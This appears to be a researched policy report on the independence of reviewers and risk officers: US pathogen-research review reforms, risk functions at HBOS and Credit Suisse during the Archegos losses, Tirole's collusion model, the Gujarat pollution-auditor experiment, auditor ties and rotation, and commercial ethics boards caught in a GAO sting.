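Two reforms are under way. The first began with an executive order in May 2025 that suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The policy that followed in July 2026 bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and sends borderline projects to the single national review body described earlier. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), agencies had 90 days to set up this body, which would put the deadline in late October. The policy's text gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to issue their own guidance, though Cobb says 120 days. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place.

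The national body takes over part of the judgment from the applicant's colleagues, but investigators still make the first decision about whether their work qualifies. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the definitions are too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Vague definitions leave more to the investigator's judgment. However, both the investigator and the institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for failing to recognise and report dangerous research. This gives universities a strong financial reason to question a star scientist's paperwork, which the NIH Guidelines seldom did in practice.

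The second reform is NIH's draft policy to replace the Guidelines. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the current Guidelines will probably apply well into 2027. The draft covers naturally occurring pathogens as well as altered organisms. Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, renewed at least every four years, and say whether an outside company runs their committee.

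NIH's draft also addresses some of what went wrong at Texas A&M. It would require institutions to tell NIH about a suspected laboratory infection within 24 hours of learning of it and later post the incident report on their websites. But institutions would still be reporting on themselves, and Texas A&M failed to report even though the law already required it to.

The draft gives local reviewers more freedom over lower-risk work. Committees could lower the containment level for risk group 2 agents without asking NIH, which they can't do now, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules. One member could approve work with unaltered risk group 2 agents, and minor amendments to any approved project, as long as the full committee heard about it afterwards. This would give committees more time for dangerous work, and the member could always refer a difficult case to the others. But the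 draft doesn't specify who chooses that member. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, supports "empowering and professionalizing" the committees, and NIH says it wants to strengthen them. Yet the draft has no equivalent of Alabama's ban on pressuring members, and it would not stop an institution from dropping a member who had voted against a powerful colleague's project.

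## Can a risk officer stop a powerful business unit?

A risk officer can seldom stop a powerful business unit alone. The officer can set a limit and report that the unit has exceeded it, but someone more senior has to make the unit comply. At HBOS and Credit Suisse, two banks that later suffered enormous losses, senior people mostly did not hold units to their limits. More encouragingly, statistical studies found that US banks with stronger risk functions fared better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, although the risk functions may not have been the reason.

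### HBOS: a risk director without a veto

Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. The bank grew fast, lent heavily against property, and needed rescuing by the British government and its rival Lloyds in 2008. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) summarises the findings of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the collapse. The Commission estimated that the Corporate Division's loans lost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, a fifth of the division's loan book. These losses and those in two other divisions would have made the bank insolvent even if it had never run short of funding.

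HBOS used the "three lines of defence", a common arrangement in which business units manage their own risks, a central risk function checks them, and internal auditors check both. The accounting firm PwC endorsed the design in 2004, on condition that the central functions had "teeth". From January 2005, the central function, Group Risk, was led by a group risk director who reported to the chief executive and sat on the executive committee. But Jo Dawson, the first to hold the post, told the Commission that the role "was not an authority, it was an influence", and that Group Risk could not veto any decision. Her evidence appears in *The failure of HBOS plc*, the report of an inquiry by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA.

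The inquiry shows that there were few effective checks on the Corporate Division's lending. A group committee set limits on lending to each sector of the economy, but typically raised a limit when the division reached or exceeded it. Group Risk examined a sample of loans after the division had approved them, and tested only whether the division had followed its own procedure. Internal audit did not judge the quality of the loans either, because it believed that Group Risk or the business had the expertise for that. In practice the heads of the Corporate and International divisions approved each other's large loans, so each had a reason to be lenient because he would need the other's approval for his own.

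Raising a limit can be a legitimate decision, but HBOS had no group-wide statement of how much risk it wanted until November 2007. Before then, the committee could raise a limit without anyone having to say that the bank was taking more risk than it had intended.

The risk directors were also poorly placed to resist. Three people held the post in about three years, none for longer than 18 months. Two had never worked in risk, and the third had little experience of credit risk. The Commission, quoted in the law firm Bright Law's *Case study*, called them "fatally weakened" by their inexperience, the power of the divisions, and the knowledge that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. This is patronage, because a risk director who blocked the Corporate Division's loans might antagonize a future boss. Dawson said she had a strong team, including a specialist from a large consultancy.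 She moved to a more senior job after about a year.

#### The dismissal of Paul Moore

Paul Moore was HBOS's head of regulatory risk until the chief executive, James Crosby, removed him in November 2004. Moore says he warned the board that July that the bank was "going too fast" and that its focus on sales had outrun its controls. He also says the minutes left his warnings out. The journalist Ian Fraser sets out both men's accounts in *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby’s claims*.

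Crosby told the Commission that he had not removed Moore for challenging the business. The finance director, who had overseen the risk functions, was retiring, and Crosby wanted to raise their standing by putting a risk director on the executive committee. He said he chose Dawson because she knew the business and had enough standing in the bank to give risk "clout". The new structure had no suitable role for Moore, so he became redundant. Crosby also said that an independent investigation, overseen by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, had found no merit in Moore's allegations.

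Moore replied that his job could not have become redundant, since regulators required the bank to have someone in it. He also cited a memo in which Crosby wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone". Neither point settles the matter, because the bank could have given the required duties to somebody else, and the memo shows who made the decision but not why. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, KPMG investigated and found that Moore had not lost his post for being "excessively robust" in doing his job. Moore's objections to the investigation are more persuasive. KPMG was also the bank's auditor at the time, and Moore says it failed to interview key witnesses.

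Other evidence supports Moore's general complaint, whatever the reason for his removal. According to Compliance Monitor, the FSA found in December 2004 that Group Risk still lacked the influence it needed over the business. Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk, who had joined Moore in challenging Dawson's appointment, left in late 2005. By then HBOS had lost its three most senior and best-qualified risk staff. Colleagues would have noticed that two of the three had objected to putting someone with a background in sales in charge of risk.

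Keeping Moore might not have saved the bank. Crosby described Moore's expertise as the treatment of customers in retail banking and insurance, and the largest losses came from corporate lending. The FSA later censured the bank because its Corporate Division had pursued risky lending between 2006 and 2008, after Moore had gone, despite known weaknesses in its controls. But an outspoken risk officer might have warned the board about those weaknesses more forcefully.

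### Archegos: limits that moved with the client

Unlike HBOS's risk directors, who had no veto, Credit Suisse's risk staff had formal limits that the business was supposed to obey. The bank still lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, traces what happened to each warning.

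Archegos managed the money of Bill Hwang, whose earlier fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It bet on a few companies' shares through swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client when the shares rise and the client pays the bank when they fall. The client deposits a margin, a sum that protects the bank if the client cannot pay. Archegos's swap margins averaged about 20% until 2019, when Archegos asked for lower margins and Credit Suisse agreed to a standard rate of 7.5%.

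These margins were also fixed in dollars, so as Archegos's bets gained value, the bank's protection shrank relative to the position. Suppose a client takes a $100 million position and deposits $7.5 million. If the shares double, the bank pays out the gain but still holds only $7.5 million, which is now 3.75% of a $200 million position. A 10% fall then costs $20 million, and if the client can't pay, the bank loses $12.5 million.

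Two teams watched this risk. Prime Services Risk belonged to the business unit and negotiated margins with clients. Credit Risk Management was independent of the business unit and set two limits for Archegos. The first was $20 million of potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The second was $250 million of scenario exposure, the loss in a simulated market crash after subtracting the margin. The table lists the main warnings from Credit Risk Management.

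| Date | Warning or request from credit risk staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was over ten times its limit | The business said it was comfortable with the margins |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure was $828 million | The business suggested a new margin system but never introduced it |
| August 2020 | Archegos should not add to its bets at existing margins | The business asked for a milder crash test, and credit risk staff agreed |
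| September 2020 | A new oversight committee should discuss Archegos | The committee set no deadline |
| February 2021 | Archegos should deposit another $1 billion | The business asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million |
| March 2021 | Archegos's swap positions were four times the next-largest client's | The committee settled on a fallback request for $250 million, which the bank never collected |

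The milder test used a 20% fall in developed-market shares instead of the old test's 30%. Archegos still exceeded its limit by nearly 100%. Early in 2021 the credit risk staff downgraded Archegos's credit rating while raising its potential exposure limit to $50 million and its scenario limit to $500 million.

#### Who outranked whom

The credit risk analyst assigned to Archegos pressed hardest. In September 2020 he told his supervisor that the colleagues in Prime Services Risk he would trust to "have a backbone" had all left, and that a salesperson was now running the team. The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk properly. When the two followed up, the team assured them it was making progress.

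The salesperson was a managing director who had handled the Archegos account for several years. He took over Prime Services Risk in 2020 after its head died unexpectedly, and he remained the bank's main contact with Archegos. The analyst was therefore asking a far more senior colleague to be firm with his own longstanding client. The investment bank's CRO and head of equities outranked both of them and sat on the oversight committee, which the CRO co-chaired. Credit Suisse's report found that neither executive set a deadline or took the problem to more senior executives. The group's CRO and the head of the investment bank did not recall hearing of Archegos before March 24, two days before it defaulted.

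The bank's rules help explain why the problem went no further than the oversight committee, which was meant to bring dangerous clients to senior executives' attention. The investment bank's CRO had to sign off any breach of a scenario limit above $125 million, but only a breach above $1 billion had to go to the global chief credit officer. In July 2020 Archegos was about $578 million over its limit. The committee was supposed to refer a case upwards only if its members disagreed, and they seldom did.

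Nobody formally overrode the credit risk staff. They agreed to the milder test, proposed the higher limits, and twice supported a temporary exception for Archegos, arguing that a sudden margin increase could do "irreversible damage" to the relationship. The file therefore shows a series of approvals, as would the file of an ethics committee that reversed itself after a phone call. The last and most expensive approval came between March 11 and 19, when both teams approved payments returning $2.4 billion to Archegos while it ignored the bank's request for better margin terms.

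The credit risk staff also worked with poor information, some of which the business controlled. They could not run their own crash tests on a client's portfolio, so they had to ask the business to run them. In February 2021 the head of Prime Services Risk learned that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. He had an analyst design more forgiving rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Paul Weiss found no evidence that he told the credit risk staff about the $3 billion figure. The committee's fallback request of $250 million was less than a fifth of the $1.3 billion, and no member could remember where the figure came from.

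#### Favouritism or general laxity?

Some of this looks like deference to a valued client and a senior colleague. When the credit risk staff proposed the extra $1 billion, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". But Credit Suisse was lax with other clients too. An internal audit in October 2020 found 1,004 open limit breaches. The 180 caused by new trading or changes in collateral were 47 days old on average, and the 824 caused by market movements averaged 100 days. The bank had also changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and both risk teams distrusted the results because of errors in the data. When everyone doubts the measure, an analyst of any rank who reports a breach will be easy to ignore.

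Credit Suisse had already lost $214 million in March 2020, when the hedge fund Malachite collapsed. The loss was far larger than either of the bank's limits for the fund, and an internal review found that staff had paid too little attention to early warnings, including limit breaches. The same analyst covered Malachite and Archegos. The bank created the oversight committee in response to the Malachite loss, and Archegos was on the agenda of the committee's first meeting.

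The directors who commissioned the investigation stood to benefit from its finding that nobody had told them about the danger. But Paul Weiss interviewed more than 80 people and collected over 10 million documents, and its report strongly criticizes the executives just below board level. The report also says that Archegos probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions, so stricter enforcement might have reduced the loss without preventing it. BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank ousted nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

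### Measuring the strength of a risk function

HBOS and Credit Suisse are famous because they failed, so as evidence they have the same weakness as the medical scandals. A better test compares many banks, including those that did well. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) compares 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

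From the banks' annual filings, Ellul and Yerramilli collected six facts for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether the bank had a CRO or equivalent
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
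- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined the six measures into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which weights the measures so that their sum best captures how banks differ. The weights come from the data, so the researchers don't have to decide whether, for example, pay matters more than committee meetings.

A typical CRO was not very powerful. Banks had one in 81% of the yearly observations, but the CRO was an executive officer in only 40% and one of the five best-paid executives in 21%. Companies only have to publish the pay of their top five executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the pay measure for most observations. When a CRO was outside the top five, they assumed a salary slightly below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. This assumption probably overstates the standing of many CROs, and Ellul and Yerramilli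 argue that it makes a link between the index and lower risk harder to detect.

Their main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The average was 4.7%. To find out whether the index predicted tail risk, they estimated an equation of this form:

tail risk this year = a + b × (index last year) + effects of size, profits, bad loans and other traits

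If b is negative, banks with stronger risk functions had smaller losses on their worst days.

#### The results

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 did better in 2007 and 2008. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and a return on assets that was higher by 89% of the average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking these figures literally, because they come from a simple comparison between banks in two unusual years.

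Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the effect on tail risk was worthwhile but fairly small, and would not make a reckless bank safe. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5% lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13% lower in comparisons of the same bank across years. For an average bank, this would reduce the typical fall on its worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

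In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with a high index held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that set off the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. In the later version, neither finding remains statistically significant once the equation allows for the unusual behaviour of the very largest banks, so it is less clear what the stronger risk functions stopped their banks from doing.

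It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the CRO. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index, the CRO's relative pay predicted higher profits in the crisis, while the quality of the board's risk committee mainly accounted for the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part predicted tail risk. A well-paid CRO may need directors who understand the warnings, and HBOS largely lacked such directors. It had no board risk committee, and until 2007 none of its non-executive directors had run a banking operation.

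#### Pay and reporting lines

Ellul and Yerramilli describe a 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Benjamin Keys and three colleagues. It found that lenders that gave the risk manager a larger share of the pay going to their five best-paid executives had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued. Relative pay is a crude measure of power, but defaults show fairly directly whether a lender approved loans it should have refused.

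In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Broader measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not predict better results.

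Moore had made a similar argument from experience. He told the Commission that risk staff faced a conflict of interest when they had to report concerns to executives responsible for growth, according to City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. With a direct line to the board, risk staff can at least bypass an executive whose plans their warning threatens. At Credit Suisse, though, the warnings stopped just below the top executives, with the investment bank's CRO and head of equities, so the group CRO could not have passed them on.

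### Were the safer banks just more cautious?

A cautious bank might appoint a powerful CRO and also avoid dangerous loans, so the two could go together even if the CRO never stopped anything. Ellul and Yerramilli take this possibility seriously, and some of their evidence supports it. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes its risk function, and that even a severe loss may not change either.

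Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for fixed differences between banks, such as a permanently cautious culture. Tail risk still fell when a bank's index rose. But a bank can become more cautious, for example under a new chief executive, and might then promote its CRO and cut its risks in the same year. This comparison can't separate the effect of the promotion from the effect of the greater caution.

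To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for a source of change in a bank's risk function other than the bank's own caution. Most banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, partly because of the Russian crisis and partly because a 1999 law had let them enter new businesses. For each bank, they calculated the average change among other banks of similar size and used it to predict the bank's own index in later years. A higher predicted index was associated with lower tail risk. One bank's growing caution is unlikely to have changed how its competitors organised their risk staff, so caution alone probably does not explain the result.

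This method assumes that the competitors' changes affected a bank only through its risk function, but banks of similar size have other things in common. If supervisors began watching all large banks more closely after 1998, that might have led those banks both to appoint stronger CROs and to take fewer risks. In the long-run comparison, the competitors' changes also did not predict a bank's own index very strongly. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, was 9.2, and researchers usually want at least 10.

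Another test allowed for the possibility that past losses lead a bank to change its risk function, and produced the same result. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes to risk cannot "entirely" explain their findings. They add that both explanations probably matter and that the two are very difficult to tell apart.

A law that forces banks to change offers a cleaner test. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act and the rules under it required larger US banks to have a board risk committee, and the largest to have a CRO as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that did not. It found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk. The paper had suggested that banks might comply but treat the new rules as a nuisance.

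These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli's index is higher when a CRO has senior rank and high relative pay, whereas a bank can meet a legal requirement by appointing someone with neither. A bank that chooses to promote its CRO probably also has directors who want to hear from that person. The evidence therefore supports giving a CRO high standing more than it supports just creating the post, but it doesn't show how much standing helps in a bank whose leaders don't want advice.

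A risk officer's real standing can be hard to judge from outside the firm. When HBOS reorganised in 2005, it put a risk director on its executive committee, which an index built from annual filings would have counted as an improvement. The filings would not have shown that the director had no veto, or that two experienced risk managers had opposed the appointment.

### Influence that rank does not supply

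Most of this research treats a risk officer's power as a matter of position, but *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo, 2015) found that formal position was only part of the explanation. The study followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. They also gained influence by building personal connections with decision-makers and by making tools, such as reports and models, that those decision-makers found useful. A risk manager who keeps their distance and sends correct reports may be independent but have no effect on decisions.

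This complicates the usual case for separating reviewers from the people they review. Informal lobbying often happens in private conversations, but so does much of the persuasion that a risk function depends on. An executive is more likely to listen to an unwelcome warning from someone who has helped before and clearly understands the business. The research was a field study of two banks, so it can show how risk managers won attention but not whether the banks became safer as a result. A risk manager might also have gained influence by being agreeable.

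HBOS provides some support for the idea. Peter Hickman, its third group risk director, said that Group Risk challenged the Retail Division much more effectively than the Corporate Division. Group Risk had no veto over either division, but it knew more about retail. Many of the bank's senior managers had come from retail banking, and the Retail Division had long runs of data on how its loans performed. Hardly anyone outside the Corporate Division understood its most complicated deals. According to Bright Law's extract from the Commission's report, the Retail Division was also more willing to accept challenge, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

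But risk staff who work closely with a business unit can come to share its goals. The risk staff inside HBOS's divisions knew the business well, and their pay depended partly on their division's performance. Their position was similar to that of Boeing's in-house certification engineers, who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf but are paid by Boeing. The regulators' inquiry into HBOS concluded that the risk staff had become too close to their divisions' goals. The problem was worse in Prime Services Risk at Credit Suisse, because its head had spent years trying to keep Archegos happy.

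At Credit Suisse, the team close to the business knew how much margin Archegos ought to deposit but did not want to demand it. A second team, independent of the business, wanted more margin but lacked the figures and the seniority to insist. A better arrangement would give the independent team its own access to trading data and regular contact with the traders, while leaving decisions about its pay and promotion to people who don't earn money from the client. Outside auditors face a related difficulty because they depend on their clients for both information and fees.

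Banks can also reduce a junior analyst's need for influence by deciding in advance what happens after a client breaches a limit. After the Archegos loss, Credit Suisse set minimum margins and strict time limits for bringing clients back within their limits. Under rules like these, the business has to argue for an exception, instead of the analyst having to argue for enforcement, as happened in 2020. The rules offer little protection if the person who grants exceptions does so too readily. Before the loss, Credit Suisse's guidance was that a fund with Archegos's new, lower rating should have a potential exposure limit of no more than $10 million, but in February 2021 the investment bank's CRO approved a limit of $50 million for Archegos.

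## Does it matter who chooses and pays an outside reviewer?

It probably matters a good deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors hired by the industrial plants they audited falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the legal limit. An experiment took hiring and payment away from the plants and also had the auditors' work checked. These reforms together cut false reports by about 80%, but the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

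A bank's risk officer reports to a boss inside the organisation under review. Financial auditors, commercial ethics boards and outside evaluators of AI labs are usually hired by the organisation they review, which can hire a different reviewer instead.

### The price of an honest report

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. It has a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it, and an agent whose work the supervisor inspects. In the working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a worker makes parts that the owner can't judge directly, so an engineer examines a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and the worker has nothing to offer him, he has no reason to lie. But if the worker can do him favours that the owner can't see, both gain when the engineer reports few faults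 and they share the benefit. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better without an engineer.

Later versions of the model allow for some of the favour's value to be lost on the way. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth B to the agent, and that a fraction k of whatever the agent gives up reaches the supervisor. The agent will give up at most B, so the supervisor can gain at most k times B. To prevent the deal, honest reporting must be worth at least that much to the supervisor:

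value of honest reporting ≥ k × B

Suppose B is 100. Honesty must then be worth at least 30 to the supervisor if the two are strangers and k is 0.3, and at least 80 if they are friends and k is 0.8. These values of k are invented, but there are good reasons to expect k to be higher between friends. A stranger who promises a favour may not deliver it, and the supervisor could hardly enforce the promise in court. Friends trust each other to repay a favour years later, know what the other would like, and can repay in ways that look innocent, such as recommending someone for a job. Tirole argues that long relationships make these deals easier to sustain, which may help explain why organisations hire consultants and move civil servants between posts.

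The principal can reward honesty with a bonus or punish lies. If the principal rechecks one report in five and always recognises a false one, the penalty must be at least 150 to deter strangers from lying (0.2 × 150 = 30) and 400 to deter friends (0.2 × 400 = 80). The threat of losing a small contract might therefore keep a stranger honest but not a friend.

An agent who chooses and pays the supervisor can offer next year's contract instead of a hidden favour. The offer is legal, and the supervisor certainly values it. The supervisor may also agree not to inspect at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and found that the principal can sometimes ignore the danger if inspection is cheap and likely to reveal something.

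The model covers patronage and favours better than it covers prestige. A reviewer who sincerely believes that a famous scientist must be right expects nothing in return for a favourable report, so a bonus for honesty may not change what the reviewer writes.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and new certification every two years, and the board could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably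 not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in collaboration with the board. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

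- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would happen.
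- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The last rule rewarded auditors for accuracy. A bonus for each violation found would give them a reason to invent violations.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that were under the old rules. The table compares the auditors' reports with these checks. Particulates are the dust and soot in a plant's smoke, and "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

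| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with repeat checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. It was convenient for auditors to invent readings just below the limit, because these passed without looking suspiciously good. The new rules greatly reduced such false readings but did not end them.

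Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the repeat check's reading from each firm's reading, gives a result in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

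#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

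Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board severely punished only extreme pollution. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

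The reforms also did not get more plants to submit to an audit. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a typical year, although they risked closure under the law.

#### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Some of the changes probably wouldn't work alone anyway. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with occasional checks. If auditors were assigned but the price of an audit didn't rise, they couldn't afford to take the samples. If auditors were paid more but never checked, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

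There is limited evidence about the effects of two parts of the new rules. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This before-and-after comparison depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. There is also tentative evidence that a recent repeat check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised those plants could be checked too.

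There is no similar clue about random assignment or central payment, the two changes to who chose and paid the auditor. Both probably helped, because they removed the plant's main way of rewarding a lenient report. But an institution that copied them without the repeat checks would be relying more on economic theory than on the experiment.

The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they were checking. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, so the effect could weaken somewhat and the benefits would still exceed the costs.

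### Classmates and former colleagues

Company accounts offer a better way to study personal ties, because companies normally pay their own auditors whether or not they have friends among them. Clive Lennox (2005) compared US companies whose executives had once worked for their audit firm with companies without this connection. The connected companies more often received clean opinions, meaning the auditor accepted their accounts without reservation. This could be favouritism, but former auditors may also keep better accounts.

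Yuyan Guan and colleagues (2016) studied auditors in China, where individual auditors sign their reports. Auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to give favourable opinions. Those clients also made more use of accounting estimates that managers can adjust to change reported profits, and they were more likely to revise their profits downwards later. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that these clients kept better books, since better bookkeeping would not lead to more downward revisions. The connected auditors also earned higher fees, which would fit Tirole's idea that the two sides share the gains.

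An audit committee is a group of company directors who oversee the audit and should protect the auditor from pressure by managers. Xianjie He and colleagues (2017) studied friendships between auditors and committee members in China, which they inferred from shared universities, shared former employers and teacher-student relationships. These ties did harm on balance, although a friend on the committee might make it easier for an auditor to stand up to managers. Connected auditors expressed reservations about the accounts less often, and the accounts contained more irregularities. The harm was concentrated in companies with weak governance, so a friendship may matter less where other people also provide oversight.

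None of these studies assigned auditors at random, so they are weaker evidence about ties than the Spanish promotion lottery. A company that wants a lenient audit may look for an auditor who went to school with its finance director, and the tie would then be partly a result of the company's intentions. But two graduates of the same university may never have met, and counting them as friends would make the effect of friendship look smaller than it is.

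### What rotation has achieved

Rotation replaces auditors before they get too close to a client. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US rules have required the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but the audit firm can keep the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for mandatory rotation of audit firms at the time, but the reform law left it out.

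Rotating audit partners seems to help uncover old mistakes. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China made clients correct their accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have taken more care because a successor would see the file, as Gujarat's auditors did when someone might repeat their readings. In the United States, Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a change of partner, but found no evidence that they made fewer new ones.

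Rotating audit partners weakens a friendship with the client but doesn't remove the commercial motive, because the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Even rotating whole firms may not be enough. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were common because the plant also chose the next firm. Rotation also loses the knowledge an auditor has built up about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better in complex fields where an auditor needs time to learn the client's books.

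### Ethics review for a fee

Commercial IRBs, also called independent IRBs, review studies for a fee and don't belong to the institution doing the research. According to GAO, their share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. A dean can't threaten a commercial board's members with the loss of tenure or laboratory space, but the board needs customers to keep paying for its reviews.

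In 2009, GAO's head of special investigations told Congress about an undercover test of these boards (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). His investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device that surgeons would leave inside women to aid healing after surgery. They based the device on a real surgical product that the FDA had taken off sale, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They sent the proposal to three commercial boards.

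Two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and a member of the other later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. It never asked for the animal results. It also did not check a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, which a search of the agency's online database would have exposed. It mainly asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

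*IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) names the third board as Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. Coast presented itself as the victim. In a statement in CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, it said it had discovered that the proposal was fraudulent and had a duty to report it. Boards have to trust applicants to some extent, and none of the three questioned the forged licence, but the other two saw that the study was dangerous without realising it was fake. Coast closed that spring after an FDA warning letter and had to find new boards for about 300 active trials, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

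One approval out of three is weak evidence of how often commercial boards fail. The investigators picked boards that required relatively little paperwork, which may have made a lax one easier to find, and they tested no university boards for comparison. University boards approved flawed protocols in Goldman and Katz's 1982 study.

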